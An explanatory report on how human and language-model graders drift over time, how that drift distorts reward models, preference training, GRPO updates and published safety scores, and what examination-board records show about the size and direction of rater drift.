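# Drift in Human and Model Graders: Effects on Reward Signals and Safety Evaluations

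## What grader drift is and where graders sit in AI training and testing

Grader drift is a systematic change over time in how a grader scores the same work. The grader may be a person, such as an examiner marking essays, or a language model instructed to score another model's output. In *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park (2011) traces the knowledge that scores depend on the grader back to 1890, and describes a 1961 experiment in which 53 readers judged 300 essays and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. Drift adds a second difficulty, because a single grader's scoring can also change over time.

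AI developers depend on graders at almost every stage of their work, and OpenAI was already checking its labellers for drift in 2020. Here, a rater is a human grader, a judge model is a language model that grades outputs, and a rubric is the written criteria that either applies.

### The path of one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether paracetamol is safe to take with a cold remedy. The chatbot gives the daily limit and warns that many cold remedies already contain the drug.

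During training, the developer shows a rater this answer beside another from the same model, perhaps one that only suggests asking a pharmacist. The rater picks the better one, and the choice becomes a preference label. Collecting enough labels can take months, and the developer usually pools early and late ones as if raters had applied the same standard throughout.

Raters cannot read every answer that training generates, so the developer fits a reward model to their labels. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, r. The usual method links these numbers to the labels by a logistic curve:

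P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With equal numbers, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A, measured in logits. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model in training, so that its answers get higher numbers. A rater who becomes harsher on both answers equally still makes the same choice, but one who starts to care more about the missing warning may choose differently, and the reward model will fit the new choice.

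A developer can also skip the labels and have a judge model score the paracetamol answer against a rubric. That score serves directly as the training reward, so any change in the judge affects the policy at the next training step.

Developers also use graders after training. In a safety evaluation, the developer runs the finished model on a set of prompts, and raters or a judge model mark each response as acceptable or not. The published safety score is often the share of responses marked acceptable. After release, grading continues on live traffic. In the common arrangement described in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a judge model scores interactions, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean, and an on-call team gets an alert when the mean falls. Sometimes the judge also controls what users see. In the system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*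 (2026), the judge's verdicts determine whether a short explanation of a recommendation is shown as written, revised and then shown, or dropped.

### Severity, discrimination and the use of a scale

Severity is how low a grader tends to score work of a given quality; its opposite is leniency. Discrimination is how well a grader tells better work from worse. Graders can differ widely in severity but discriminate about equally well. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their average severity differed by as much as 219 points. Yet each judge's scores correlated with human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have thought the judges nearly interchangeable.

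Park uses a model from signal detection theory in which a grader perceives the quality of an answer with some error, then compares that perception with a set of internal cut-offs. A four-point scale needs three cut-offs. If all three move up, the grader has become more severe. If the outer two move outwards, scores of 1 and 4 become rare and the grader shows centrality, a preference for the middle of the scale. If they move inwards, those scores become more common. Discrimination is how far apart the grader perceives good and bad work to be, relative to the error.

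The error is random noise, so the same answer can get a 3 today and a 2 tomorrow even if no cut-off has moved. Averaging many scores reduces the noise but doesn't change severity. Sunkavalli found this with repeated calls to the same judge, which made scores more stable but no more accurate.

Centrality, the tendency to give middle scores, can hide a grader's ability to tell good work from bad. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked twenty recent models to review machine-learning papers on a four-point scale, and they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72. On a separate set of papers with known decisions, ratings from two OpenAI models separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. The same models' estimates of each paper's percentile among all submissions separated them noticeably better.

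Whether changes in severity or discrimination matter more depends on how the scores are used. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into quality classes, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect. This is plausible because the model estimates each rater's cut-offs and can adjust for a shift in them, but it cannot recover distinctions the rater never made. A safety score computed as a raw share gets no such correction, so a shift in severity directly changes the published score.

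### Patterns of drift

Any of these properties can change over time. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, treated drift as an interaction between rater and time, meaning that raters change in their own ways as scoring goes on. They named three pairs of drift patterns.

Primacy and recency are changes in severity. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* (Coetzee and Monteiro, 2019) defines primacy as progressively harsher scoring, which favours whoever is scored early. Recency is progressively more lenient scoring. A rater shows changing centrality when their scores increasingly cluster around the middle of the scale, and changing extremism when the scores spread towards the ends. Practice makes a rater more accurate over time, and fatigue makes them less accurate.

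Some of these patterns are easier to detect than others. On simulated ratings, Wolfe and colleagues could classify raters usefully for the severity and centrality patterns, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. For practice and fatigue, the chance of detection exceeded one half only when the effect was very large, probably because growing severity moves a rater's average, while fatigue mostly adds scatter. Such changes also occur in real ratings. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied essay ratings from a 2002 American examination and found that some raters' accuracy changed as scoring progressed, while other raters changed how they used the scale.

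The vocabulary applies only partly to judge models. A judge model does not tire, and its standards usually change abruptly, when someone replaces the version, rather than gradually. But a new version can differ from the old one in severity, centrality and discrimination, just as a human rater can change in these ways over several months.

### Four causes of a changed score

A score that moves over time may reflect a change in the outputs, the grader, the standard or the mix of tasks. Intent separates a change in the standard from a change in the grader. Park uses the word "drift" only when raters redefine their criteria unintentionally. A developer who decides that every answer about medicines must now name a maximum dose has revised the standard, and scores should fall until the policy learns to meet it.

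The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are for a chatbot from January to June. Only one thing changes in each June row.

| | Share of hard tasks | Mean, easy tasks | Mean, hard tasks | Overall mean | January answers, scored again in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 25% | 8 | 4 | 7.0 | – |
| June: worse answers | 25% | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| June: harsher grader | 25% | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
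| June: stricter rubric | 25% | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| June: more hard tasks | 50% | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

A chart of the overall mean would show the same fall from 7.0 to 6.0 in every case. Splitting the scores by difficulty reveals the changed mix. Rescoring the January answers distinguishes worse answers from a harsher grader. Anchor sets apply the same idea, using fixed items with trusted reference grades that graders rescore at intervals. The table doesn't distinguish a harsher grader from a stricter rubric. To do that, the developer needs a dated record of the rubric or a second scoring of the old answers under the old rubric.

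Changes in the answers and in the grader can also cancel out. If the answers improve by a point while the grader becomes a point stricter, the score stays the same and the improvement goes unnoticed.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which scores rose by 0.88% with each successive station of a practical medical exam. That study attributed the rise to the examiners, but the students might have improved as the day went on. To separate the two explanations, Yeates and colleagues placed identical videos of student performances early in the sequence for some examiners and late for others. The mean score was 19.9 early and 18.6 late, on a scale from 6 to 27. Because the performances were identical, the difference came from the examiners. The effect is small, but the exam's overall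 scores showed no downward trend, so an analyst without the repeated videos would have concluded that no examiner had drifted.

A change in the grader can be mistaken for a change in performance, and the reverse. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that drift between two scoring occasions biases the estimated change in performance, and that the same issue arises when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new engine is better. Li describes two serious errors a team can make with a deployed chatbot. It may withdraw a sound product because the judge became stricter, or dismiss a real decline as a change in the judge.

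### Frozen weights in a drifting pipeline

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. Freezing a judge model's weights keeps its grading standard fixed only as long as everything around the model stays fixed too.

The version of a judge model can change while its name stays the same. Developers often use judge models through a provider's service, and Sunkavalli notes that several model names there are aliases, which the provider can point to a different model. To detect such changes, he had every judge score the same twelve essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. These checks caught the loss of one judge, which the provider withdrew partway through the study and which then returned no responses.

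Changing the prompt can also change a grader's ratings. When Guo replaced the system prompt (the standing instructions that a client program sends ahead of each request) with a single line, the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 placed on the accept side fell from 82% to 57%. The same replacement left all 24 ratings from the later Claude Opus 5.5 unchanged, so a developer who tested the new prompt only on the later model would have thought it harmless.

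Serving software, which runs the weights and handles requests, is a third route to drift. The size of its effect is hard to say, because Sunkavalli's comparisons between versions test new weights together with whatever serving software came with them and can't separate the two effects. This report counts replacing the model, its prompt or its serving software as a version change.

Finally, the inputs can change while the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge losing agreement with the intended human standard because users, application policies or the kinds of cases have changed. This is not grader drift as defined here, since the judge would still give the same answers the same scores. However, a judge that matched human opinion on short answers about medicines may match it poorly when the answers are long tables, and its scores would then mislead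 anyone who relies on them.

### Why agreement does not rule out drift

Teams often check their graders by comparing them with one another. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, distinguishes consensus, where graders give the same scores, from consistency, where they put the work in the same order. In his data from a German language examination, one pair of raters gave identical scores to only 24% of their shared essays, although their scores correlated at 0.66. One of the two never scored an essay lower than the other did. The stricter rater agreed much better with a third, giving identical scores to 60% of their shared essays, with a correlation of 0.84. But their agreement can't show whether they were accurate or just about equally severe, a problem Eckes calls the agreement–accuracy paradox.

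Raters can also drift together over time without their agreement changing. If two raters give an answer 7 and 6 in January and 6 and 5 in June, both have become a point harsher, but the gap between them is the same, and over many answers their correlation need not change either. Raters who attend the same briefings and get the same feedback can easily drift together, as can judge models that one provider updates at once. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes how some statistical models account for this with a term for the average severity of all raters at a given time.

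If human raters' standards shift together, a safeguard against drift in a judge model can pass the raters' drift on to the model. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a process in which a panel of raters labels a sample of about 300 texts each week. The judge model and each rater are measured against the panel's majority label, and if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater, it is re-tuned on the newly labelled data. This check is sensible as long as the panel's standard stays the same. If that standard changes and the judge does not, the judge will appear to have drifted, and re-tuning will pull it towards the panel's new standard unless someone notices the problem during the manual review before deployment.

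## What a changing grader does to a learned reward: the mathematics

### Single scores cannot separate progress from drift

The simplest model of a score has three parts:

score = quality − severity at time t + noise

Severity carries a minus sign because a more severe grader gives lower scores. Suppose a developer grades each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) only in the month it comes out of training. Over many answers the noise averages out, which leaves two numbers:

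January mean = q₁ − s₁

June mean = q₂ − s₂

The difference between the two mean grades is (q₂ − q₁) − (s₂ − s₁), where q is the policy's quality and s is the grader's severity. Adding the same number to q₂ and s₂ leaves the June mean unchanged. If the means are 6.2 and 6.8, the policy may have improved by 0.6 under a steady grader, improved by 1.6 under a grader who became a point harsher, or worsened by 0.4 under a grader who became a point more lenient. Collecting more grades of the same kind doesn't distinguish these cases, because it only makes the two means more precise.

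Statisticians call this a failure of identification. It arises in examinations when separate groups of raters mark separate groups of candidates. Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, a manual page for the rating-analysis program Facets, warns that infinitely many sets of estimates then fit the data equally well. It adds that anyone who takes raw scores at face value is assuming that all judges are equally severe. A chart of a chatbot's mean score over several months depends on the same assumption. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that comparisons within a connected set of grades remain valid, so the developer can still rank two checkpoints that the same grader scored in June.

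Shared items supply the missing equation. If the grader scores the January answers again in June, their new mean is q₁ − s₂. The original January mean minus this new mean is the change in severity, and the June mean minus the new mean is the policy's improvement. In the example, a rescored mean of 5.2 would mean that the grader became 1.0 harsher and the policy improved by 1.6. Li proves a version of this for anchor sets, showing that only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. The subtraction is also valid only if severity changed equally for old and new answers. A grader who became harsher only on long answers would look steady on an anchor set of short ones.

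A developer can also mix answers from both checkpoints and have them graded together in random order. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in language-processing papers, had annotators mark items as annoying or not. For items from 2026, one annotator marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the change affected all categories alike, so it affected comparisons between categories less than it affected the rates themselves.

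### What cancels in a comparison

Preference labels avoid part of the problem, because the rater judges both answers at the same time. The Bradley–Terry model, the logistic curve that links rewards to labels, depends only on the difference r_A − r_B. If the rater becomes more severe and marks every answer down by s, the difference becomes (r_A − s) − (r_B − s) = r_A − r_B, so the probability that the rater prefers A stays the same.

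The shift may even vary from one prompt to the next. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. So if a rater becomes harsher on all medical answers by the same amount, their comparisons between two answers to the same medical question don't change.

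The cancellation fails if the two answers were graded against different standards. Some developers may build pairs from single scores, taking the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. If the grader scored A in January and B in June, the difference in scores is (r_A − r_B) + (s₂ − s₁), so drift can change which answer is labeled as preferred.

It also fails if the rater changes how much weight to put on a criterion. Let the reward be usefulness plus w times caution. Then

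r_A − r_B = (usefulness_A − usefulness_B) + w × (caution_A − caution_B)

A change of Δw in the weight changes the gap by Δw × (caution_A − caution_B), which is zero only when the answers are equally cautious. Suppose answer B gives just the daily limit for paracetamol (usefulness 2, caution 0), while answer A adds a warning but is less clear (usefulness 1.5, caution 1). At w = 0.2 the gap is −0.3 and the rater picks A 43% of the time, but at w = 1 the gap is +0.5 and the rater picks A 62% of the time. The same algebra applies to length, tone or any other property that differs between the answers.

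### Pooling labels from different months

A reward model trained on pooled labels doesn't receive the date of each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is missing from the reward model's input, and the date of labelling is one of their examples. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives across all hidden contexts.

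Borda count measures how often an answer wins, which can fail to reflect how strongly raters prefer it. Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair come from early raters who slightly prefer the brief answer, and 40% from later raters who strongly prefer the one with a warning. If every rater always picks the answer they value more, the brief answer wins 60% of comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 logits higher, however strongly the later raters feel. If the developer had collected 60% of the labels in the later period, the answer with the warning would have won. The learned reward therefore depends on the share of labels collected in each period as well as on the raters, and discounting old labels is one way to change that balance.

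Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward learned by averaging over hidden context still ranks answers by average utility if the deviations caused by that context are independent and follow the same, reasonably behaved distribution for every answer. A grader's passing moods might meet this condition, but a growing preference for caution doesn't, because it raises the utility of cautious answers and leaves that of the others unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the comparisons can recover the order of average utility in every case, even with unlimited labels.

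Their experiment shows how pooling two standards can affect a reward model. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. This dataset used two standards deliberately, but a reward model would pool labels from before and after an unrecorded change of standard in the same way.

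### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to the condition raters are in while they work (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. In their model, each label comes from a rater in some state, each state has its own reward function, and the reward model fits the average of the resulting probabilities. In the simplest case, a fraction f of the labels comes from a shifted state that changes the probability of preferring an answer by δ:

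pooled probability = original probability + f × δ

If raters' states vary independently around a stable standard, their effects average out as labels accumulate. But if one state is persistently more common and pushes judgements in one direction, a bias of f × δ remains no matter how many labels the developer collects, even when the raters are independent of one another.

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and distressing material may also shift together. This correlation does not change the average shift, but it reduces the amount of independent information in the labels. For clusters of n raters with correlation ρ within each cluster, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48, and the standard error of a 50% preference rate rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage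 points. If a fifth of the labels shifted by 15 points, the pooled rate would move by 3 points. That is nearly two standard errors with independent raters but less than half of one with these clusters, so an analyst would struggle to detect the bias.

Random carelessness, by contrast, weakens the reward signal but can't reverse a majority preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless label as a coin flip. If a fifth of labels are coin flips, a true preference of 73% appears as 68% in the labels, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 logit to 0.78.

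Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but no evidence that the shift occurs. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. They point out that a developer might overlook such a shift because reward models are usually tested for agreement with held-out human labels, which contain the same bias if they come from the same raters.

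### How training amplifies a small error

Training the policy can turn a small error in the reward into a large change in behaviour. The standard objective is to maximise average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. A small β lets the policy move further. The ideal solution is

optimal policy(y) = base policy(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

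where Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which is why a constant severity shift has no effect here either. For two answers, Z drops out:

odds of A against B = base odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

An error of Δ in the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds by e^(Δ/β). With an error of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A small drift can cause an error of 0.2 logits, which corresponds to a preference rate of 55% where the true rate is 50%. The table gives the factor for this case and for the 3-point shift in the rater-state example.

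| Change in preference rate | Error in reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | 0.12 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.20 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 55 |

How visible the change is depends on what the base policy already does, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also points out. Suppose the base policy puts an unnecessary warning in 10% of its answers, and the reward model overrates every warning by 0.2 but otherwise scores all answers equally. At β = 0.1, the share with a warning rises to 45%. If the base policy wrote such warnings in only one of every thousand answers, the share would still be below 1%.

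The factor of 7.4 is not a general estimate. Doubling both β and the rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Training that stops early also reaches only part of the ideal change.

The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy directly to the labels. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its base probability, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. If a change in the labels shifts the fitted reward gap between two responses by Δ, the policy's log-odds between them shift by Δ/β, exactly as they do with a separate reward model.

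### Training on comparisons within a group

When a judge model or an automatic checker supplies the reward, developers often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the grader takes a point off every answer, the group mean also falls by a point and the advantages don't change. Nor do they change if the grader halves every difference between answers, because the standard deviation they are divided by halves too. On a coarse scale, however, a grader who favours the middle may give every answer the same score, which makes every advantage zero.

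#### A stricter pass mark

Many graders only pass or fail an answer, and for them a change in severity does not act as a constant offset. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of the G answers in a group pass, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G. The update is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all pass or all fail. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group produces no update is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

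Suppose a grader becomes stricter, and the pass rate on a prompt of medium difficulty falls from 50% to 10%. With eight answers per group, the chance of a silent group rises from under 1% to 43%. On an easy prompt whose pass rate falls from 95% to 50%, the chance drops from 66% to under 1%. The policy now learns less from the first prompt and more from the second, although the developer has not changed the mix of prompts. Silent groups are already common. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, so a stricter grader would change which prompts fill the batch.

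The pass mark also affects the groups that do count. In a group of 16 with eight passes, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 3.87, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates. The update for the whole group is smaller, but far more of it depends on a single verdict, which is a problem if that verdict is wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that leaving out silent groups causes another distortion. At a true pass rate of 10%, the remaining groups of eight have an average pass rate of about 18%, so a correct answer appears less exceptional than it is. Above a pass rate of 50%, a correct answer appears more exceptional than it is, so the error reverses if a change in the pass mark moves the rate across 50%.

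If two graders with different pass marks each score half of the prompts, they won't have equal influence. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that each source of preferences has a weight roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass rate. A source with a 50% pass rate gets a relative weight of 0.5, and one with a 10% pass rate gets 0.3.

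In real training data, a small change in strictness can have small effects. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied several automatic checkers to 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. A strict checker that required an exact match with the reference answer left 67.0% of groups silent, and a looser one that ignored formatting differences left 64.8% silent. Switching between them changed the sign of at least one answer's advantage in only 0.53% of groups. The checkers agreed on most answers, so these figures are weak evidence about judges that disagree more often. Xin also found that errors within a group were correlated at 0.53, so eight answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, although shared prompt difficulty may explain some of this correlation. Even when a group is silent, the KL term can still pull the policy towards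 the base policy.

#### Two judge versions in one group

Constant offsets cancel only when one standard applies to the whole group. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give the general formula, in which the error left in an answer's reward gap is the judge's error on that answer minus the average error in its group. Suppose the old judge version scores four of the eight answers and a new version, one point harsher, scores the other four. Relative to the group mean, the answers scored by the new version lose half a point and the rest gain half a point.

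If answers are assigned to versions at random, these errors average out over many groups and only add noise. Otherwise they create a bias. For example, long answers take longer to generate, so if the provider replaces the judge while a batch is running, the new version may score more of the long answers. A harsher new version would then push the policy towards shorter answers, even if that version ignored length when scoring.

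A judge causes similar errors, even when its version stays the same, if the weights it assigns change from one answer to the next. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash score reworded versions of the same travel plans, each made for several people, and assign a weight to each person. For plans serving eight people, changes in the weights alone shifted the score by an average of 14% of the spread among the reworded versions, and by 38% at the 95th percentile. Rewording caused these shifts rather than the passage of time, but they affect the reward in the same way as a rater's changing weight on caution. The error is largest when a plan suits some people much better than others.

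Such errors matter most when the answers are close in quality. Suppose the judge's errors are independent, normally distributed and vary as much as the true quality of the answers. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, an answer one standard deviation better than average in a group of eight would get a negative advantage about 14% of the time.

### What the algebra leaves to measurement

The cancellation results are exact within their models. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a constant change in severity cannot affect their comparisons. The harm from other changes has to be measured, because the formulas take the size of the drift as an input. The formulas also either assume that the reward model fits the labels perfectly and the policy reaches its optimum, or describe only a single training step. None of them models the feedback loop in which a changed policy produces new kinds of answers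 and the grader's standard shifts in response.

Experiments can at least show whether differences between graders affect the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubric under five different judges. The model scored 0.257 on the medical benchmark HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the judge. Their method subtracts the group mean, so a constant difference in severity could not have produced that range. But they compared five different judge models rather than one grader at two dates.

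Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis about human raters would be less likely if preference labels stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topics, model versions and rubric changes. Their most direct prediction is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they prefer validating answers. Testing this requires records of individual raters' work, which are proprietary.

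## Records from examinations: how much trained raters drift

Examination boards have measured drift among trained raters for decades, and their records give a first idea of its size. The boards train many raters on a shared rubric and check their scores against expert scores for the same responses. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between raters gradually departing from the shared criteria within one scoring session and raters applying the criteria differently in separate sessions. Most studies of a single round of marking found small average changes or none. Changes in individual raters over months and years have been harder to predict.

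### Drift within one round of marking

Each essay in the American Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature examination received a single rating, so there was no second rating to compare it with. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, had a panel of experienced readers agree on ratings for a set of benchmark essays, then gave copies to the ordinary readers during live scoring. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, summarise Myford and Wolfe's findings from this examination, which covered 101 raters and 28 check essays. A small proportion of raters changed significantly in severity, some becoming harsher and others more lenient. Unstable raters mostly departed from their usual standard at a single check rather than following a trend, so one bad check is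 weak evidence of a lasting change in a rater's severity.

Other groups of raters drifted mostly in one direction. Baird and colleagues describe a study by Pinot de Moira and others in which 78 raters of an English writing test became slightly more severe over several weeks. Congdon and McQueen studied a week of marking in which nine raters became more severe and one became more lenient, although Park counts 16 raters in the same study.

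Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied England's national curriculum tests and found large changes within individual raters but no common direction of drift. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report on the 2008 writing test for pupils of about 14, gives the size of the average changes. The two analyses probably share data, so they should not count as independent findings.

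The Bristol analysis compared markers with an expert panel at a series of checks. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too severe and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, new markers had become half a mark more lenient and experienced markers a quarter of a mark. Both groups had drifted towards the experts' standard, but the same script would on average have earned more at the end of the series than at the start.

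Baird and colleagues also analysed three years of AS-level geography and psychology examinations, which English pupils usually take at about 17. They found no evidence that markers in either subject changed how they marked during the marking period.

A much larger set of records comes from English tests that about 1.7 million pupils in 11 US states and territories took in spring 2017. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 raters and 644,670 scores they gave to expert-scored responses hidden among their ordinary work. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average gap between rater and expert was 0.16 on a rater's first day and barely changed afterwards, though individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day. The analysis measured the size of the gap but not whether the rater was too lenient or too severe. A rater who moved from one point too lenient to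 one point too severe would have appeared stable, so the result is stronger evidence about accuracy than about severity.

### Clinical examinations

Medical schools often test practical skills with a circuit of short stations, each with its own examiner. Studies of these examinations differ on the direction of drift. McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, found that ratings rose from one time slot to the next. Yeates and colleagues cite a study by Hope and Cameron in which scores fell. Coetzee and Monteiro found almost no drift in an examination for nurses who had trained abroad. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations*, found that differences between days reversed from year to year.

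| Study | Data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin and colleagues | 14 resident doctors, ten 12-minute stations | Ratings rose by 0.88 percentage points per time slot |
| Hope and Cameron | Third-year medical students | Scores fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups |
| Coetzee and Monteiro | Five sittings of a 12-station examination | Scoring became harsher in 1 of 228 examiner scoring opportunities |
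| Burt and colleagues | 2,331 examinations over five years | No consistent direction |

The rise McLaughlin and colleagues found amounts to about 8 points between the first slot and the tenth. It was steeper at difficult stations (1.24 points per slot) than at easier ones (0.52), which they had planned to treat as support for examiner fatigue. The rise persisted when they left out the first two stations, which counts against a brief warm-up as the explanation. Practice could still explain the pattern if the residents improved most at the difficult stations.

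Researchers have also blamed fatigue for falling scores. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* reports both that fatigue lowers marks and that it raises them because tired examiners notice fewer errors. If fatigue can push scores either way, an examination board can't decide which correction to make just from knowing that an examiner is tired.

Coetzee and Monteiro suggest that access to examiner training may have limited drift in their examination. Their method may also have hidden some drift, because they analysed average scores at each station. If one examiner became harsher while another at the same station became more lenient, the average could stay the same.

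Burt and colleagues' study shows that results from a single year can be very misleading. In one of the three examinations they studied at the University of Cambridge, the odds of passing a station were twice as high on the second day as on the first in 2010, but half as high in 2012. Over all five years, the odds on the second day were 1.09 times those on the first, a difference well within chance.

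### From one year to the next

Some examination boards estimate how severe each rater is and adjust that rater's scores accordingly. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested how long such estimates stay useful, using ratings from four components of a clinical skills examination for US medical licensing. Over several months the adjustments lost much of their value, and in some cases made the scores worse. Park adds that the adjustments worked over a period of one to two months but could be ineffective or counterproductive after only five or six.

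Adjusting for raters' severity with old estimates can make scores less accurate if their severity has since changed. If raters differ in severity as much as before but their order has changed, subtracting the old estimates adds more error than it removes once the correlation between old and new severity falls below 0.5.

Choosing raters who seem stable doesn't prevent drift. Park describes a three-month study by McKinley and Boulet in which some examiners drifted significantly even though all of them were considered stable. In the AS-level data of Baird and colleagues, markers' severity in one year correlated moderately with their severity in another year for geography, but not significantly for psychology. However, the differences between markers were small, so a high correlation was unlikely.

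*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed so much that their past records poorly predicted how they would rate at the next sitting. The group as a whole became more stable when the same raters returned, and less stable when retention was low and many raters were new. An AI developer that changes its labelling vendor halfway through a project may face a similar disruption, even if each new rater passes the same entry test.

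*Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) is the longest comparison of severity across large American tests. It covers three consecutive administrations of a multi-state programme, from 2016 to 2018, and measures raters against expert-scored responses. Scoring in mathematics was relatively stable, but raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

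### Why the directions differ

Raters' starting points account for some of the disagreement. The English markers who began too severe became more lenient, and markers who began too lenient could reach the same standard by becoming harsher. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found this kind of convergence in the Golden State Examination, a Californian high-school test. Raters scoring an essay drifted towards the group's mean severity over five successive periods. A study of such a group could find many individual changes but no general trend.

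Random noise can look like convergence. A rater who seems unusually harsh in one period partly because of noise will tend to seem less harsh in the next, even if their standard stays the same. Unlike noise of constant size, real convergence also narrows the spread of severity across the whole group.

Raters can also become less accurate by moving towards the group's mean, for example when a rater who matches the experts drifts towards a group that is too lenient. The Bristol analysis avoids this ambiguity because it used expert marks as the reference.

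Drift also depends on the task. Palermo and colleagues found that severity moved in opposite directions on different traits of the same essays, so a general tendency to become harsher or more lenient cannot fully explain it. Someone who checks only an overall score could miss both changes. A developer could likewise fail to notice that raters have become stricter about factual errors and more tolerant of poor style.

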